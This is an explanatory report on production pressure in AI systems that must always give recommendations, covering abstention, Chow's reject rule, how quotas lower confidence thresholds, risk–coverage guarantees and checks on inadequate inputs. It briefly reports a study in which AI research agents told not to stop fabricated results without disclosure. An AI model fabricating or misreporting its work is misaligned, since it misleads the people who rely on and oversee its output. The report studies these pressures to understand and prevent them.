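# Production pressure on AI systems that are expected to always output recommendations

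## What abstention and production pressure mean

Production pressure on an AI system is any rule, reward or expectation that puts the number or speed of the system's outputs ahead of their quality. Suppose a police office uses a face-matching program that must return a name for every photograph, and an officer submits a blurred frame from a car-park camera. The program converts the frame into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for the faces on file, and returns the name of the closest match. Some face on file is always the closest, so the program can return a name even for a blur. The officer sees a name that looks like any other result, and it counts toward the day's total.

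A trained model returns a prediction for any input by default, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) treats that default as the problem its field exists to solve. Someone has to build in the option of returning nothing, and the people who run the system then have to accept the cases it leaves unanswered. Any organisation that counts what a system produces, whether intelligence reports, nominated targets or closed support tickets, has a reason not to accept unanswered cases.

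### What a system can return

A *recommendation* is an output meant to guide a decision, such as the name in this example, a diagnosis or a proposed target. *Abstention* means declining to give a recommendation on a case because it would be too likely to be wrong, as when the program returns "no name" for the blurred face. A *flag* is a notice that a case's inputs are missing, stale, corrupted or inconsistent, for example "face too blurred to compare". *Deferral* is abstention that passes the case to a person or another system, as when the program forwards the blurred face to a human face examiner.

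A system can flag a case and still fail to abstain on it. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave questions that lacked a necessary fact to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Even after they trained one model on such questions, its reasoning mentioned the missing information in 77.8% of cases, but it withheld an answer in only 63.6%. Similarly, the face-matching program could label the blurry photo "poor image" and still print a name, and an officer in a hurry would read the name rather than the warning.

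Deferral is probably the easiest kind of abstention for a busy organisation to accept, because work on the case continues. Untrained models tend to overestimate their competence and attempt questions they cannot solve. To address this, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before attempting an answer, whether to solve a question or delegate it to a stronger system.

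Researchers define abstention differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, defines it as refusal to answer but allows for partial abstention, where a model says it doesn't know and then offers a guess. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of language models on unanswerable questions, also counts responses that express uncertainty or add caveats. Under that definition, "possibly Smith, but the image is poor" could count as an abstention. Under the narrower definition above, it is a recommendation with a flag, because a name still reaches the officer and adds to the total. Abstention rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare directly.

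### Confidence, thresholds and errors

*Selective prediction* is the study of systems that answer some cases and abstain on the rest, and it dates back to work from 1970. The system usually attaches a score, its *confidence*, to its own answer, such as 0.62 for the closest match to the blurred image. The designer picks a *threshold*, the confidence score below which the system abstains. With a threshold of 0.80, the system would abstain instead of naming that match. In the notation of *Deep Gamblers* (2019), the system returns f(x) if g(x) ≥ h and abstains otherwise, where f(x) is the answer to input x, g(x) is the score and h is the threshold.

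The score is useful only if it is well *calibrated*, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the program is right. Among all the photographs to which a well-calibrated program assigns a score of 0.80, about 80% of the names are correct. Wen and colleagues report that language models are often poorly calibrated, whether researchers derive confidence from the model's internal probabilities or ask the model to state it as a number. If the score is badly calibrated, a threshold of 0.80 may let through names that are right only half the time.

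*Coverage* is the share of cases on which the system gives a recommendation, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those cases. If a face-recognition program receives 1,000 photographs, names someone in 800 and gets 40 of those names wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. The 200 photographs in which it named no one do not count toward selective risk.

The program may have been wrong to abstain on some of those 200. If it would have named 120 of them correctly, it is *over-abstaining*, which means abstaining on cases it would have answered well enough to be useful. A manager who complains of too few names can be right, since a system that abstained on everything would make no errors but would be useless.

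A system can have a sensible coverage figure and still abstain on the wrong cases. One of the models that Yang and colleagues trained chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics questions itself, very close to the 81.8% it was able to solve. But only 79.0% of its individual choices were correct, because it kept some questions that it should have passed on and passed on others that it could have solved.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes ways of deciding how often a system should abstain by what the designer fixes in advance. The designer can assign a penalty to each error and each abstention, and derive the threshold for abstaining from those penalties. The designer can instead set a tolerable error rate and have the system answer as many cases as that rate allows. A third option is to fix the share of cases the system must answer, called its coverage,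 and minimize errors at that level. Fixed coverage is in effect a *quota*, a required minimum number or share of outputs in a given period, and the error rate then depends on how hard the cases are.

### Three reasons for not answering

A face-recognition program might rightly return no name for any of three reasons. The system may be unsure, as with a sharp photograph of one of two identical twins who are both on file. The input may be inadequate, as with a blurred photograph. Or the request may be objectionable, as when a stalker sends a clear photograph.

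Wen and colleagues likewise divide the research on language models by three reasons to abstain. The query may be unanswerable, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer may conflict with human values. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) found that small language models represent these three kinds of abstention in partly shared and partly distinct ways.

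When studying production pressure, it helps to ask what would make a case answerable. A sharper photograph would fix the blur, and a better matching program might tell the twins apart. No improvement to the image or the program would make the stalker's request acceptable, and the decision to refuse him has nothing to do with the chance of error. This report covers only cases of uncertainty and inadequate input. Kirichenko and colleagues also leave refusals based on safety, policy or copyright to other work. Their example of inadequate input is a question from a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

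Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish *ambiguity*, where the model cannot reliably tell the possible answers apart, from *novelty*, where the input is unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken. The two need different safeguards. A threshold on the model's confidence can catch ambiguous cases, but it is a poor guard against novel ones because the model may assign high confidence to answers about inputs it was never trained to handle. For novel cases, a designer can add a separate filter that rejects the input before the model produces an answer.

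### Where "production pressure" comes from

The term "production pressure" comes from research on workplace safety, and its best-known definition comes from anaesthesia. In 1994 Gaba and colleagues published a survey of anaesthetists in California. Carayon (2007), in *Production Pressures*, quotes their definition of the term as pressures and incentives on staff "to place production, not safety, as their primary priority". Of those who replied, 49% had seen such pressure lead a colleague to do something they thought unsafe. Respondents said surgeons urged them to go ahead with cases instead of cancelling, which is how an anaesthetist abstains. They also felt an internal pressure to get on with surgeons and avoid delays. Fewer than half of the 647 people contacted replied, so the survey is good evidence that the experience was common but doesn't reliably show how often it harmed patients.

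Carayon describes an anaesthetist who was already supervising three operations when he had to cover for a sick colleague at short notice. He protested, gave in, and in his hurry injected a longer-acting muscle relaxant than he intended. The patient needed help with breathing for about half an hour but suffered no lasting harm. Carayon grants that nobody can prove the rush caused the mistake, though the anaesthetist had never made it before.

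Later writers widened the term. *Production Pressure and Anesthesia Professionals* (Prielipp, 2020) includes metrics in the definition alongside pressure and incentives, which brings it close to the meaning needed for AI. The definition at the start of this section is broader still. It covers any conflict between output and quality, because a wrong name or diagnosis is a failure even when nobody is physically at risk.

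*Risk management in a dynamic society*, by the Danish safety researcher Rasmussen (1997), describes how whole organisations give way to pressure toward cost-effectiveness. Workers look for ways to do a job with less effort, managers push for lower cost, and together they move the work toward the boundary of what is safe, usually by small steps that each look reasonable. His example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people managed cargo loading, passenger numbers, scheduling and docking practice, and each made local savings without being able to see how the savings combined. Overlapping safeguards make this worse, because a breach of one has no visible effect while the others hold. A face-matching office could lower its threshold a little each quarter and notice nothing as long as its reviewers caught the extra errors.

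*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced this drift in a computer simulation, which shows that the account is internally consistent but not how often real organisations behave that way. *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources*, a study of workplace safety, treats production pressure and commitment to safety as separate, and an organisation may have high levels of both. Rasmussen warned that excessive safety margins tend to erode under pressure, which is an argument against setting a threshold so high that the system abstains too often.

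Production pressure affects a face-matching program through the people who choose its training rewards, set its threshold, write its instructions and design the form that its output has to fill. Unlike an anaesthetist, the program cannot feel the pressure itself.

### The forms it takes

- A minimum count requires so many reports a week or names a day. The number can stay vague: in an experiment with AI agents, *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) used messages from a manager who was unhappy with the number of people reached, such as "I need a serious number by end of day". None of the messages gave the agent permission to break a rule.
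- A speed target limits the time for each case. Prielipp describes hospital staff under growing demands to stay on schedule and shorten the gap between operations. A time limit may leave no room for a second look at a doubtful input.
- Comparison with last year's total turns each result into the next minimum. Rasmussen describes a style of management that plans from last year's result and treats any departure from the plan as an error to remove. A year with more blurred photographs would then look like a year of poor work.
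- Payment per output rewards a supplier for each name or each closed ticket and pays nothing for an abstention, however sound.
- An output format with no field for "cannot say" forces an answer without anyone having to ask for one. Wen and colleagues report that adding "None of the above" to a multiple-choice question helps language models abstain. An instruction can close the same exit. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) gave AI research agents a task whose data were missing, and a prompt that forbade them to stop or report failure raised the rate of undisclosed fabrication from 3.2% to 20.6%.

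Giving an AI system a "cannot say" field may not be enough to let it abstain. Carayon describes a car plant where managers told assembly workers they could stop the line when they had a problem. Workers who did so risked being singled out as the weak link, so in practice stopping the line was not an option. Similarly, an AI system's operators can treat a "cannot say" output as a fault report.

### From input to performance measure

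A case passes through seven links, and pressure can enter at each.

1. *Input.* Staff can send in poorer photographs, or older records, to keep the number of cases up.
2. *Quality check.* Operators can loosen the filter for bad inputs or switch it off, since every case it stops is a lost output.
3. *Confidence score.* Developers can train a model with rewards for correct answers and none for abstention, which teaches it to guess and can leave its confidence too high.
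4. *Threshold.* A manager can lower it until enough cases pass.
5. *Output.* Instructions, deadlines or a rigid form can demand a name where the system would otherwise have returned none.
6. *Reviewer.* A person with a set number of cases to clear each hour has little time to question a name, and may resent an abstention because it makes more work.
7. *Performance measure.* The organisation can count names and leave errors uncounted, and when it turns this year's count into next year's target, it renews the pressure on every earlier link.

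## How a quota lowers the threshold for answering

Whether an AI system should answer a case depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the best rule for this choice in pattern recognition. A quota shifts the threshold the rule produces, even when the harms and the system's confidence scores stay the same.

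### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong name costs the face-matching office 1 unit, an abstention costs d units and a correct name costs nothing. Let p be the probability that the closest match is correct. Returning the name has an expected cost of 1 − p, the chance that it is wrong. Abstaining costs d whatever happens. The program should therefore answer when 1 − p is no greater than d, which means

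p ≥ 1 − d.

If an abstention is penalized a fifth as heavily as an error, d is 0.2 and the program should answer when p is at least 0.8. A smaller penalty for abstaining raises the threshold. If the two penalties were equal, the threshold would be zero and the program should name someone for every photograph.

The office may also want to reward correct names, or to count a loss when the program withholds one. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold for this general case. If A is the gain from answering instead of abstaining when the answer is right, and B is the gain from abstaining instead of answering when it is wrong, the system should answer when p is above B/(A + B). With Chow's costs, A is d and B is 1 − d, so the threshold is again 1 − d.

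### Adding a quota

Now the office requires the program to name someone in at least a share c of the photographs. Let a be 1 when the program answers a photograph and 0 when it abstains, and let E[ ] stand for the average over all photographs. The office wants the lowest average cost, E[(1 − p)a + d(1 − a)], subject to E[a] ≥ c. The standard way to handle such a condition is to add a penalty for falling short of it, at a price λ (a Lagrange multiplier) that cannot be negative:

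L = E[(1 − p)a + d(1 − a)] + λ(c − E[a]).

Answering a photograph instead of abstaining on it changes its contribution to L by (1 − p) − d − λ. The program should answer when that change is zero or less, so the rule becomes

p ≥ 1 − d − λ.

If Chow's rule already produces enough answers, λ is zero and the quota has no effect. Otherwise λ has to rise until enough photographs pass.

The price λ has the same effect as a bonus for every answer, right or wrong, though under a quota no one has to pay the bonus. Suppose the office pays its supplier b units per name. In the formula from Subramani and colleagues, the bonus adds b to A and subtracts b from B. Their sum stays the same, and the threshold falls from 1 − d to 1 − d − b.

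Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, studied a closely related problem, in which the designer minimizes the error rate at a required coverage. They proved that its solution has the same form as Chow's cost rule and the solution to a third version, which sets a fixed ceiling on errors. In all three, the system ranks cases by their risk of error and answers those below a cut-off, choosing at random among cases tied at the cut-off if it needs only some of them. A quota therefore changes the cut-off but not the order of the cases. Franc and colleagues knew of no earlier formal statement of the minimum-coverage problem, but *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with solving an equivalent problem, in which abstentions are capped, in 1957.

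### A worked example

Suppose the office receives 1,000 photographs on an ordinary day. The program's closest match has a 0.98 chance of being right for 400 of them, 0.90 for 300, 0.70 for 200 and 0.50 for 100. On a day of poor inputs, perhaps because rain has blurred the footage, the four groups contain 200, 200, 300 and 300 photographs. The penalty for an abstention is 0.2 on both days. The last column of the table adds up the penalties for errors and abstentions.

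| Day and rule | Names returned | Expected errors | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no quota | 700 | 38 | 5.4% | 98 |
| Ordinary, quota of 900 | 900 | 98 | 10.9% | 118 |
| Ordinary, answer everything | 1,000 | 148 | 14.8% | 148 |
| Poor inputs, no quota | 400 | 24 | 6.0% | 144 |
| Poor inputs, quota of 900 | 900 | 214 | 23.8% | 234 |
| Poor inputs, answer everything | 1,000 | 264 | 26.4% | 264 |

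On the ordinary day, the quota of 900 lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70, so λ is 0.10. The 200 extra names bring 60 extra errors, a failure rate of 30%. Answering the last 100 photographs as well lowers the threshold to 0.50, and half of those 100 names are wrong. The overall error rate rises only from 10.9% to 14.8%, so a manager who sees just that rate may not realize how unreliable the added names are.

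On the day of poor inputs, Chow's rule cuts the number of names to 400 and holds the error rate at 6%. To meet the quota of 900, the program has to return 500 names that it would otherwise have withheld, and 190 of them are wrong. A fixed quota therefore forces the most guessing when the inputs are worst. The total loss that day is 234 units, compared with 200 if the office switched the program off and abstained on every photograph.

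A fixed quota also stays the same however many photographs arrive. If only 900 arrived, the system would have to give an answer for every one to meet a quota of 900.

### The risk–coverage curve

Plotting the error rate at each possible quota gives the *risk–coverage curve*. In the ordinary day's example, the error rate rises from 2% at 40% coverage to 5.4% at 70%, 10.9% at 90%, and 14.8% at full coverage. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) examines which combinations of risk and coverage any learning method can reach with a given amount of data, and its curve separates these from the unachievable ones. A manager who sets a quota chooses a point on the system's curve. Reducing errors at the same quota requires a better model or a better confidence score.

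For some common kinds of classifier, El-Yaniv and Wiener also found cases where a system can guarantee zero errors only by rejecting every input. Requiring a system to make no errors can therefore be as unworkable as requiring it to always answer.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret this area as the average error rate if someone picked the required coverage at random. The area for the ordinary day is about 0.050. If the program's confidence scores were random numbers, the error rate would be 14.8% at every level of coverage and the area would be 0.148.

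An error rate alone cannot show whether a system abstains well. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that selective risk is undefined for a system that always abstains, because it gives no answers to score. Comparisons should also hold coverage, the share of questions answered, fixed. A model that learned in training when to abstain usually has a single level of coverage and error rather than a whole curve, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) adjusts a rival method's threshold until both have the same coverage, then compares their errors.

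### Choosing a threshold that guarantees an error rate

The example assumed that p is known. In practice an office has only a score, which may not match the real chance of being right, so it has to test possible thresholds on cases with known answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv did this for image classifiers in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They sorted about 5,000 labelled images by the network's confidence, tried a threshold in the middle, and used the errors above it to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. If the limit was under the target, they lowered the threshold to accept more images, and otherwise they raised it. They repeated these steps until the threshold settled.

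Their network sorted small photographs into ten categories and classified about 93.5% of them correctly when it answered for every image. With a target of 1% error, it answered for 78.6% of new test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered for 96.0% and got 4.9% wrong. The method allowed at most a 0.1% chance that the true error rate would exceed the calculated limit.

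*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies the same idea to language models in a five-step procedure.

1. Run the model on questions with known answers. Record an uncertainty score for each response and whether the response was wrong.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the responses that the system would give and the errors among them.
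3. Add a margin to the observed error rate, because a small sample may look better than the truth by luck. The simplest margin is √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where n is the number of responses given and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.
4. Choose the threshold that lets through the most responses while the error rate plus its margin stays within the target.
5. If no threshold passes, report that the target is unattainable.

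The ordinary day had 38 errors in 700 names, and with δ at 5%, the margin is 4.6 percentage points. The office observed an error rate of 5.4% but could guarantee only a rate of about 10.1%. With ten times as many test photographs and the same share of errors, the guaranteed rate would fall to 6.9%. The Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, gives about 7% even with the original 700.

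Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so the formal guarantee divides δ by the number of thresholds on a list fixed in advance. Dong and Shinnou skip this division in their experiments because they argue that the error rate changes almost steadily with the threshold. Their theorem therefore applies to a stricter procedure than the one they ran.

*Conformal* methods also use held-out cases to set limits without assuming any particular pattern in the data, but they can offer quite different guarantees. Conformal prediction produces a set of candidate answers that contains the right one at a stated rate. An office that prints a single name needs a limit on errors among the names it prints, which a guarantee about sets doesn't provide. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes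 that such guarantees differ in what they control and can't be ranked from weak to strong.

*Conformal risk control* extends the approach from sets to the average size of a loss. Its standard theorem requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains why selective answering breaks this condition. A 5% error target, for example, can be checked by adding 0.95 for each wrong answer and subtracting 0.05 for each right one. The system meets the target if the total is zero or less, so it takes 19 right answers to offset one wrong one. Loosening the threshold lets through more answers, which can raise or lower the total depending on how many are right, so the standard theorem does not directly apply.

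### Measured curves for language models

Dong and Shinnou tested seven language models on two sets of questions. They measured uncertainty by *semantic entropy*, sampling several responses to each question and measuring how much their meanings differed. The next table shows the share of multiple-choice commonsense questions that four of the models answered under different error targets, using the Clopper–Pearson bound.

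| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Answered at 5% target | At 10% | At 15% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 86.5% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 57.2% | 76.6% | 88.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 39.1% | 60.8% | 77.0% | 87.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4.1% | 13.2% | 46.8% | 64.6% |

These are all small open models, well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so the shape of the trade-off matters more than the exact rates. An organisation that required answers to 90% of the questions could not have met a 10% error target with any of them.

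The 4.1% figure for Vicuna-13B comes from a minority of the trials. Dong and Shinnou randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times, and in 86 of those splits no threshold met the 5% target. In the other 14, the error rate on the test questions averaged 5.5%, above the target. The guarantee covers the procedure as a whole, including runs that find no valid threshold. A team under pressure to produce a working threshold could rerun the calibration until one passed, but it would then be selecting splits that passed by luck.

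Changing the confidence score can change the curve even when the answers stay the same. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) scored each model's multiple-choice answers first by the probability the model gave its chosen option, and then by asking the model whether its answer was correct. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answering school science questions, switching to the second score cut the area under the curve from 0.364 to 0.143. On questions that play on common misconceptions, the same switch made the results much worse for a smaller model, TinyLlama. Its correct answers then had only a 36% chance of outranking wrong ones, so a threshold would have tended to keep the wrong answers.

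*Safety-Flag* (2026) compared the error rates of six models used as content moderators on a random half of the items and on the half where each model was most confident. The best model's error rate was 13.6% on the random half and 4.4% on the confident half. The weakest model's error rate fell only from 46.4% to 33.2%.

Counting answers can also rank two systems in the wrong order. *MuninAI* (2026) compared a language model on its own with the same kind of model inside an agentic framework built for research groups. In one comparison, the model on its own answered 84.4% of the questions and got 51.8% of those answers wrong. Inside the framework, it answered 62.8% and got 10.4% wrong. For every 100 questions, the model on its own gave about 41 correct answers and 44 wrong ones, while the framework gave about 56 correct answers and 7 wrong ones. A manager who counted answers would have preferred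 the model on its own.

### When a quota and a guarantee cannot both hold

A manager may ask for 900 names a day and an error rate of no more than 5%. On the ordinary day, the program would be right on 852 of the 1,000 photographs if it answered them all. Even if its confidence score ranked every correct match above every wrong one, the first 852 names would be right and the next 48 wrong, an error rate of 5.3%, so no threshold can meet both demands. On the day of poor inputs, 900 names would include at least 164 errors even with perfect ranking.

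*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the general formula. If a system has error rate μ when it answers everything and must keep its error rate at or below α, it has to abstain on at least a share

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of cases, provided that each answer is simply right or wrong. The reasoning is short. Let s be the share of cases answered. Errors among the answers make up at most αs of all cases, and errors among the abstentions make up at most 1 − s. These two amounts together have to account for all the errors, so μ ≤ αs + 1 − s, and rearranging gives the formula.

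For the ordinary day, μ is 0.148 and α is 0.05, so the program must abstain on at least 10.3% of photographs and can return at most 896 names. With the example's imperfect scores, it can return only 640. The same paper gives the minimum abstention rate for models that label the names of people, places and organisations in text. With a 10% limit on errors, a model with 72 billion parameters must abstain on at least 15.6% of cases, and one with 3 billion parameters on at least 35.6%.

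An office can do this calculation before it sets a quota, using only the error rate from a test in which the system answers everything. If the quota fails this check, the office needs a better system or better inputs, or it must accept more errors or ask for fewer answers. Dong and Shinnou's procedure reports that the target is unattainable. A program with a fixed quota and no error limit returns the names without any such warning.

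### Where the guarantees fail

A threshold works only as well as the score it is applied to. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) trace the shortfall from perfect ranking to several sources, including cases that are truly ambiguous, a model too simple for the task, and a score that puts cases in the wrong order. They found that the usual recalibration methods do little to correct the order, because they stretch or shrink all the scores together. Under a quota, such rescaling doesn't change which cases the program answers. If it has to answer the 900 highest-scoring photographs, the same 900 stay at the top.

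A well-calibrated score can still be useless for ranking answers. Subramani and colleagues describe a model that is right half the time and a score that gives 0.5 to every answer. The score is perfectly calibrated but provides no way to choose which answers to withhold. Chow's rule can also fail, because it assumes p is correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing images, shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

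The guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Changed inputs are probably a greater danger under production pressure, because the pressure can make the inputs worse. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) similarly tunes its thresholds on held-out data but does not claim a guarantee under changed conditions.

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) tested what happens when the evidence is corrupted after the threshold has been set. The experiment replaced the passage a question depended on but kept the question, so a careful system should have abstained. On one set of questions, the paper's own abstention rule answered only 3.6% to 7.6% of the corrupted cases, while semantic entropy still answered most of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to semantic entropy, since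 no threshold on its scores was strict enough to match the other rule's coverage. It still shows that a score can seem adequate on clean inputs yet fail to trigger abstention when the inputs no longer support an answer.

The same threshold can affect groups differently. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained standard models on five datasets and let them abstain on the cases where they were least confident. Average accuracy improved on all five, but the groups with the lowest accuracy gained less or got worse. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, answering only the most confident half of cases instead of all of them raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst. In a task on hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model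 abstained more.

The problem comes from confident errors. A model that has learned to infer hair colour partly from gender will be confidently wrong about people who break the pattern, and abstaining on doubtful cases leaves those errors in place. Jones and colleagues describe a medical version, in which models were used to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Because doctors often treat the condition with chest tubes, a model may learn to rely on the tube and miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, whose illness may be undiagnosed. A quota that raises coverage may increase the accuracy rate for such a group by adding correct answers, but it cannot remove any of the existing errors.

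Jones and colleagues had more success with a training method that makes accuracy similar across groups before the model abstains on any cases. Abstaining then helped every group, although the method requires group labels for the training cases.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) grouped science questions by difficulty and set a separate threshold for each group, with the aim of keeping each group's error rate within 10%. A single threshold for all questions broke that limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of easy and hard questions shifted, though the method aimed for no more than 5%. With separate thresholds and no shift in the mix, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials. However, the share of questions they answered fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for one model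 and from 69.5% to 47.5% for the other, which is too low for an organisation with a 70% quota.

### The case for quotas

Abstentions have drawbacks too. Each photograph without a name has to wait for a human examiner or go unanswered, and examiners have limited time. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* argues that a cap on abstentions suits situations where the main limit is how fast people can process them. If the examiners can handle 100 photographs a day, the 101st abstention does more harm than the first, and a minimum of 900 names is a crude way to account for that.

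The penalties in Chow's rule are also hard to specify. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, and ask how anyone would quantify the harm of that relative to a mistake. Franc and colleagues note that the penalties for errors and abstentions may not be measured in the same unit. A manager who cannot say whether d should be 0.2 or 0.3 may still know how much work has to get done.

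A system that follows only an error limit can also abstain far too much. In the tests by Salem and colleagues, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters would have been right on 77.7% of the science questions, but under a single threshold with a 10% error limit it answered only 29.4%. It spread its probability across several options even when its first choice was correct, so its scores made correct answers look uncertain. The choice of statistical formula can also increase abstention. With a 10% target, Dong and Shinnou's smallest model answered 38.1% of trivia questions using the simple margin and 51.7% using the exact bound, with the same questions and scores. A demand for more answers could reasonably have led someone to look for the better formula.

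A quota can also correct a wrong estimate of the penalty for abstaining. Under the rule p ≥ 1 − d − λ, the office acts as though each abstention carried a penalty of d + λ. On the ordinary day, the quota of 900 raises the penalty from the stated 0.2 to 0.3, which might be the right figure if the developers had underestimated how much trouble an unnamed photograph causes. On the day of poor inputs, the same quota raises it to 0.5, though the value of a name has not changed. An office that believes 0.3 is right can set d to 0.3 and drop the quota. The program would then still return 900 names on the ordinary day, but only 700 on the day of poor inputs, with 114 errors instead of 214.

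## Detecting and flagging inputs that cannot support a recommendation

A confidence threshold can stop a wrong name only if the program gives that name a low score. Suppose an officer investigating a burglary mistakenly uploads a photograph from last week's shoplifting case. The photograph is sharp, the man in it is on file, and the program correctly names him with a confidence of 0.98. His name has nothing to do with the burglary, but the score would pass any reasonable threshold. Confidence measures how clearly one answer beats the others for a given input. It doesn't measure whether the input is evidence about the case, so an office has to check that separately.

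### Why a model can be confident about a bad input

For a very common type of neural network, confidence can approach certainty on inputs unlike anything in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved this in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged, so a network of such units behaves like a straight-line function within each of many regions of possible inputs. Multiply every number in an input by a growing factor t, and the input eventually stays inside one region for good. From then on, the network's raw score for answer k is

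z_k = t·v_k + b_k,

where v_k and b_k no longer change. The network converts raw scores into a confidence with the formula

p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_k)),

where the sum runs over all the other answers j. If v_k is larger than every other v, each difference z_j − z_k falls without limit as t grows. Each exponential then shrinks to zero and p_k rises toward 1. Real photographs have a maximum brightness, so nobody can scale one up forever. The proof still means that a designer can't count on confidence to fall as inputs get stranger.

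Insufficient evidence can also do more harm than none. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave language models passages that lacked the facts needed to answer a question. Google's open model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passage and 66.1% wrongly with an insufficient one. Adding a passage apparently made the model more likely to answer, whatever the passage contained.

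The August 2026 experiment with replaced evidence in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* also compared the two signals. The researchers tested how well the same score separated the model's wrong answers from its right ones and replaced evidence from intact evidence. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen bad case looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. All figures are for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters.

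| Questions | One model, own errors | One model, replaced evidence | Five versions, own errors | Five versions, replaced evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about a passage | 0.786 | 0.739 | 0.844 | 0.873 |
| Trivia with a passage | 0.850 | 0.568 | 0.850 | 0.882 |
| School science with a supporting fact | 0.866 | 0.538 | 0.942 | 0.781 |

The single-model score is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first words of the answer. On the trivia and science questions, it was good for detecting the model's own errors but nearly useless for detecting a swapped passage. An office that tested its threshold only on intact inputs would have found that the score worked well and missed this weakness.

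The other score comes from five versions of the model, each fine-tuned with slightly different settings and data. It is the lowest probability that any version gives to the chosen answer. The versions tend to agree when the passage supports an answer, but their answers vary when the passage is the wrong one. The method needs five times the fine-tuning, and its advantage did not hold for a Qwen model, where a different measure of disagreement among the same five versions detected the swaps better.

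Replacing the evidence did not always make the answers wrong. On the science questions, a rule based on the five versions answered 87% to 92% of cases when given the right fact and 65% to 71% when given the wrong one, and its answers stayed accurate. The models presumably knew enough school science to ignore the wrong fact. They could not do this with a police file or a patient's scan, where everything relevant is in the input.

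### Five checks before the answer

The simplest check is whether the input is present. Software often fills an empty field with a zero or an average so that later steps can run. For example, it might assign the average age to a patient with no recorded age. Nothing in the model's input then distinguishes the filler from a measurement. The check therefore has to run before any empty fields are filled, and the record needs a separate mark for missing values.

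The next check is whether the image is legible. A simple program can detect blur by measuring how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, since a blurred photograph has few sharp edges, but it would pass a sharp picture of the back of someone's head. A more demanding check uses a second model trained on images that experts have marked as usable or unusable. Staff can defeat either check, for example by sharpening a poor police photograph until it passes.

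A legible input may be out of date. The check needs the observation date, because the upload date can make an old record look new. The acceptable age depends on how fast the facts change. Suppose 10% of the addresses in a register become wrong each year. The chance that an address is still right after t years is 0.9^t, which is 81% after two years and 73% after three. If the office requires an 80% chance, it should stop relying on addresses more than about two years old, even if the model reads them without error. Intelligence analysts who work from old target files have the same problem, and they can dismiss a warning about a file's age.

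The fourth check compares the input with other sources. It could have caught the shoplifting photograph, because the photograph's date and camera location would not match the burglary report. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not which record to correct. Agreement can also mislead, since two databases may agree only because one copied the other.

Last, the office can ask whether the input resembles the cases on which it tested the system. A common method takes the list of numbers z that the network computes from an image and measures its distance from the average μ of the training images:

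D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

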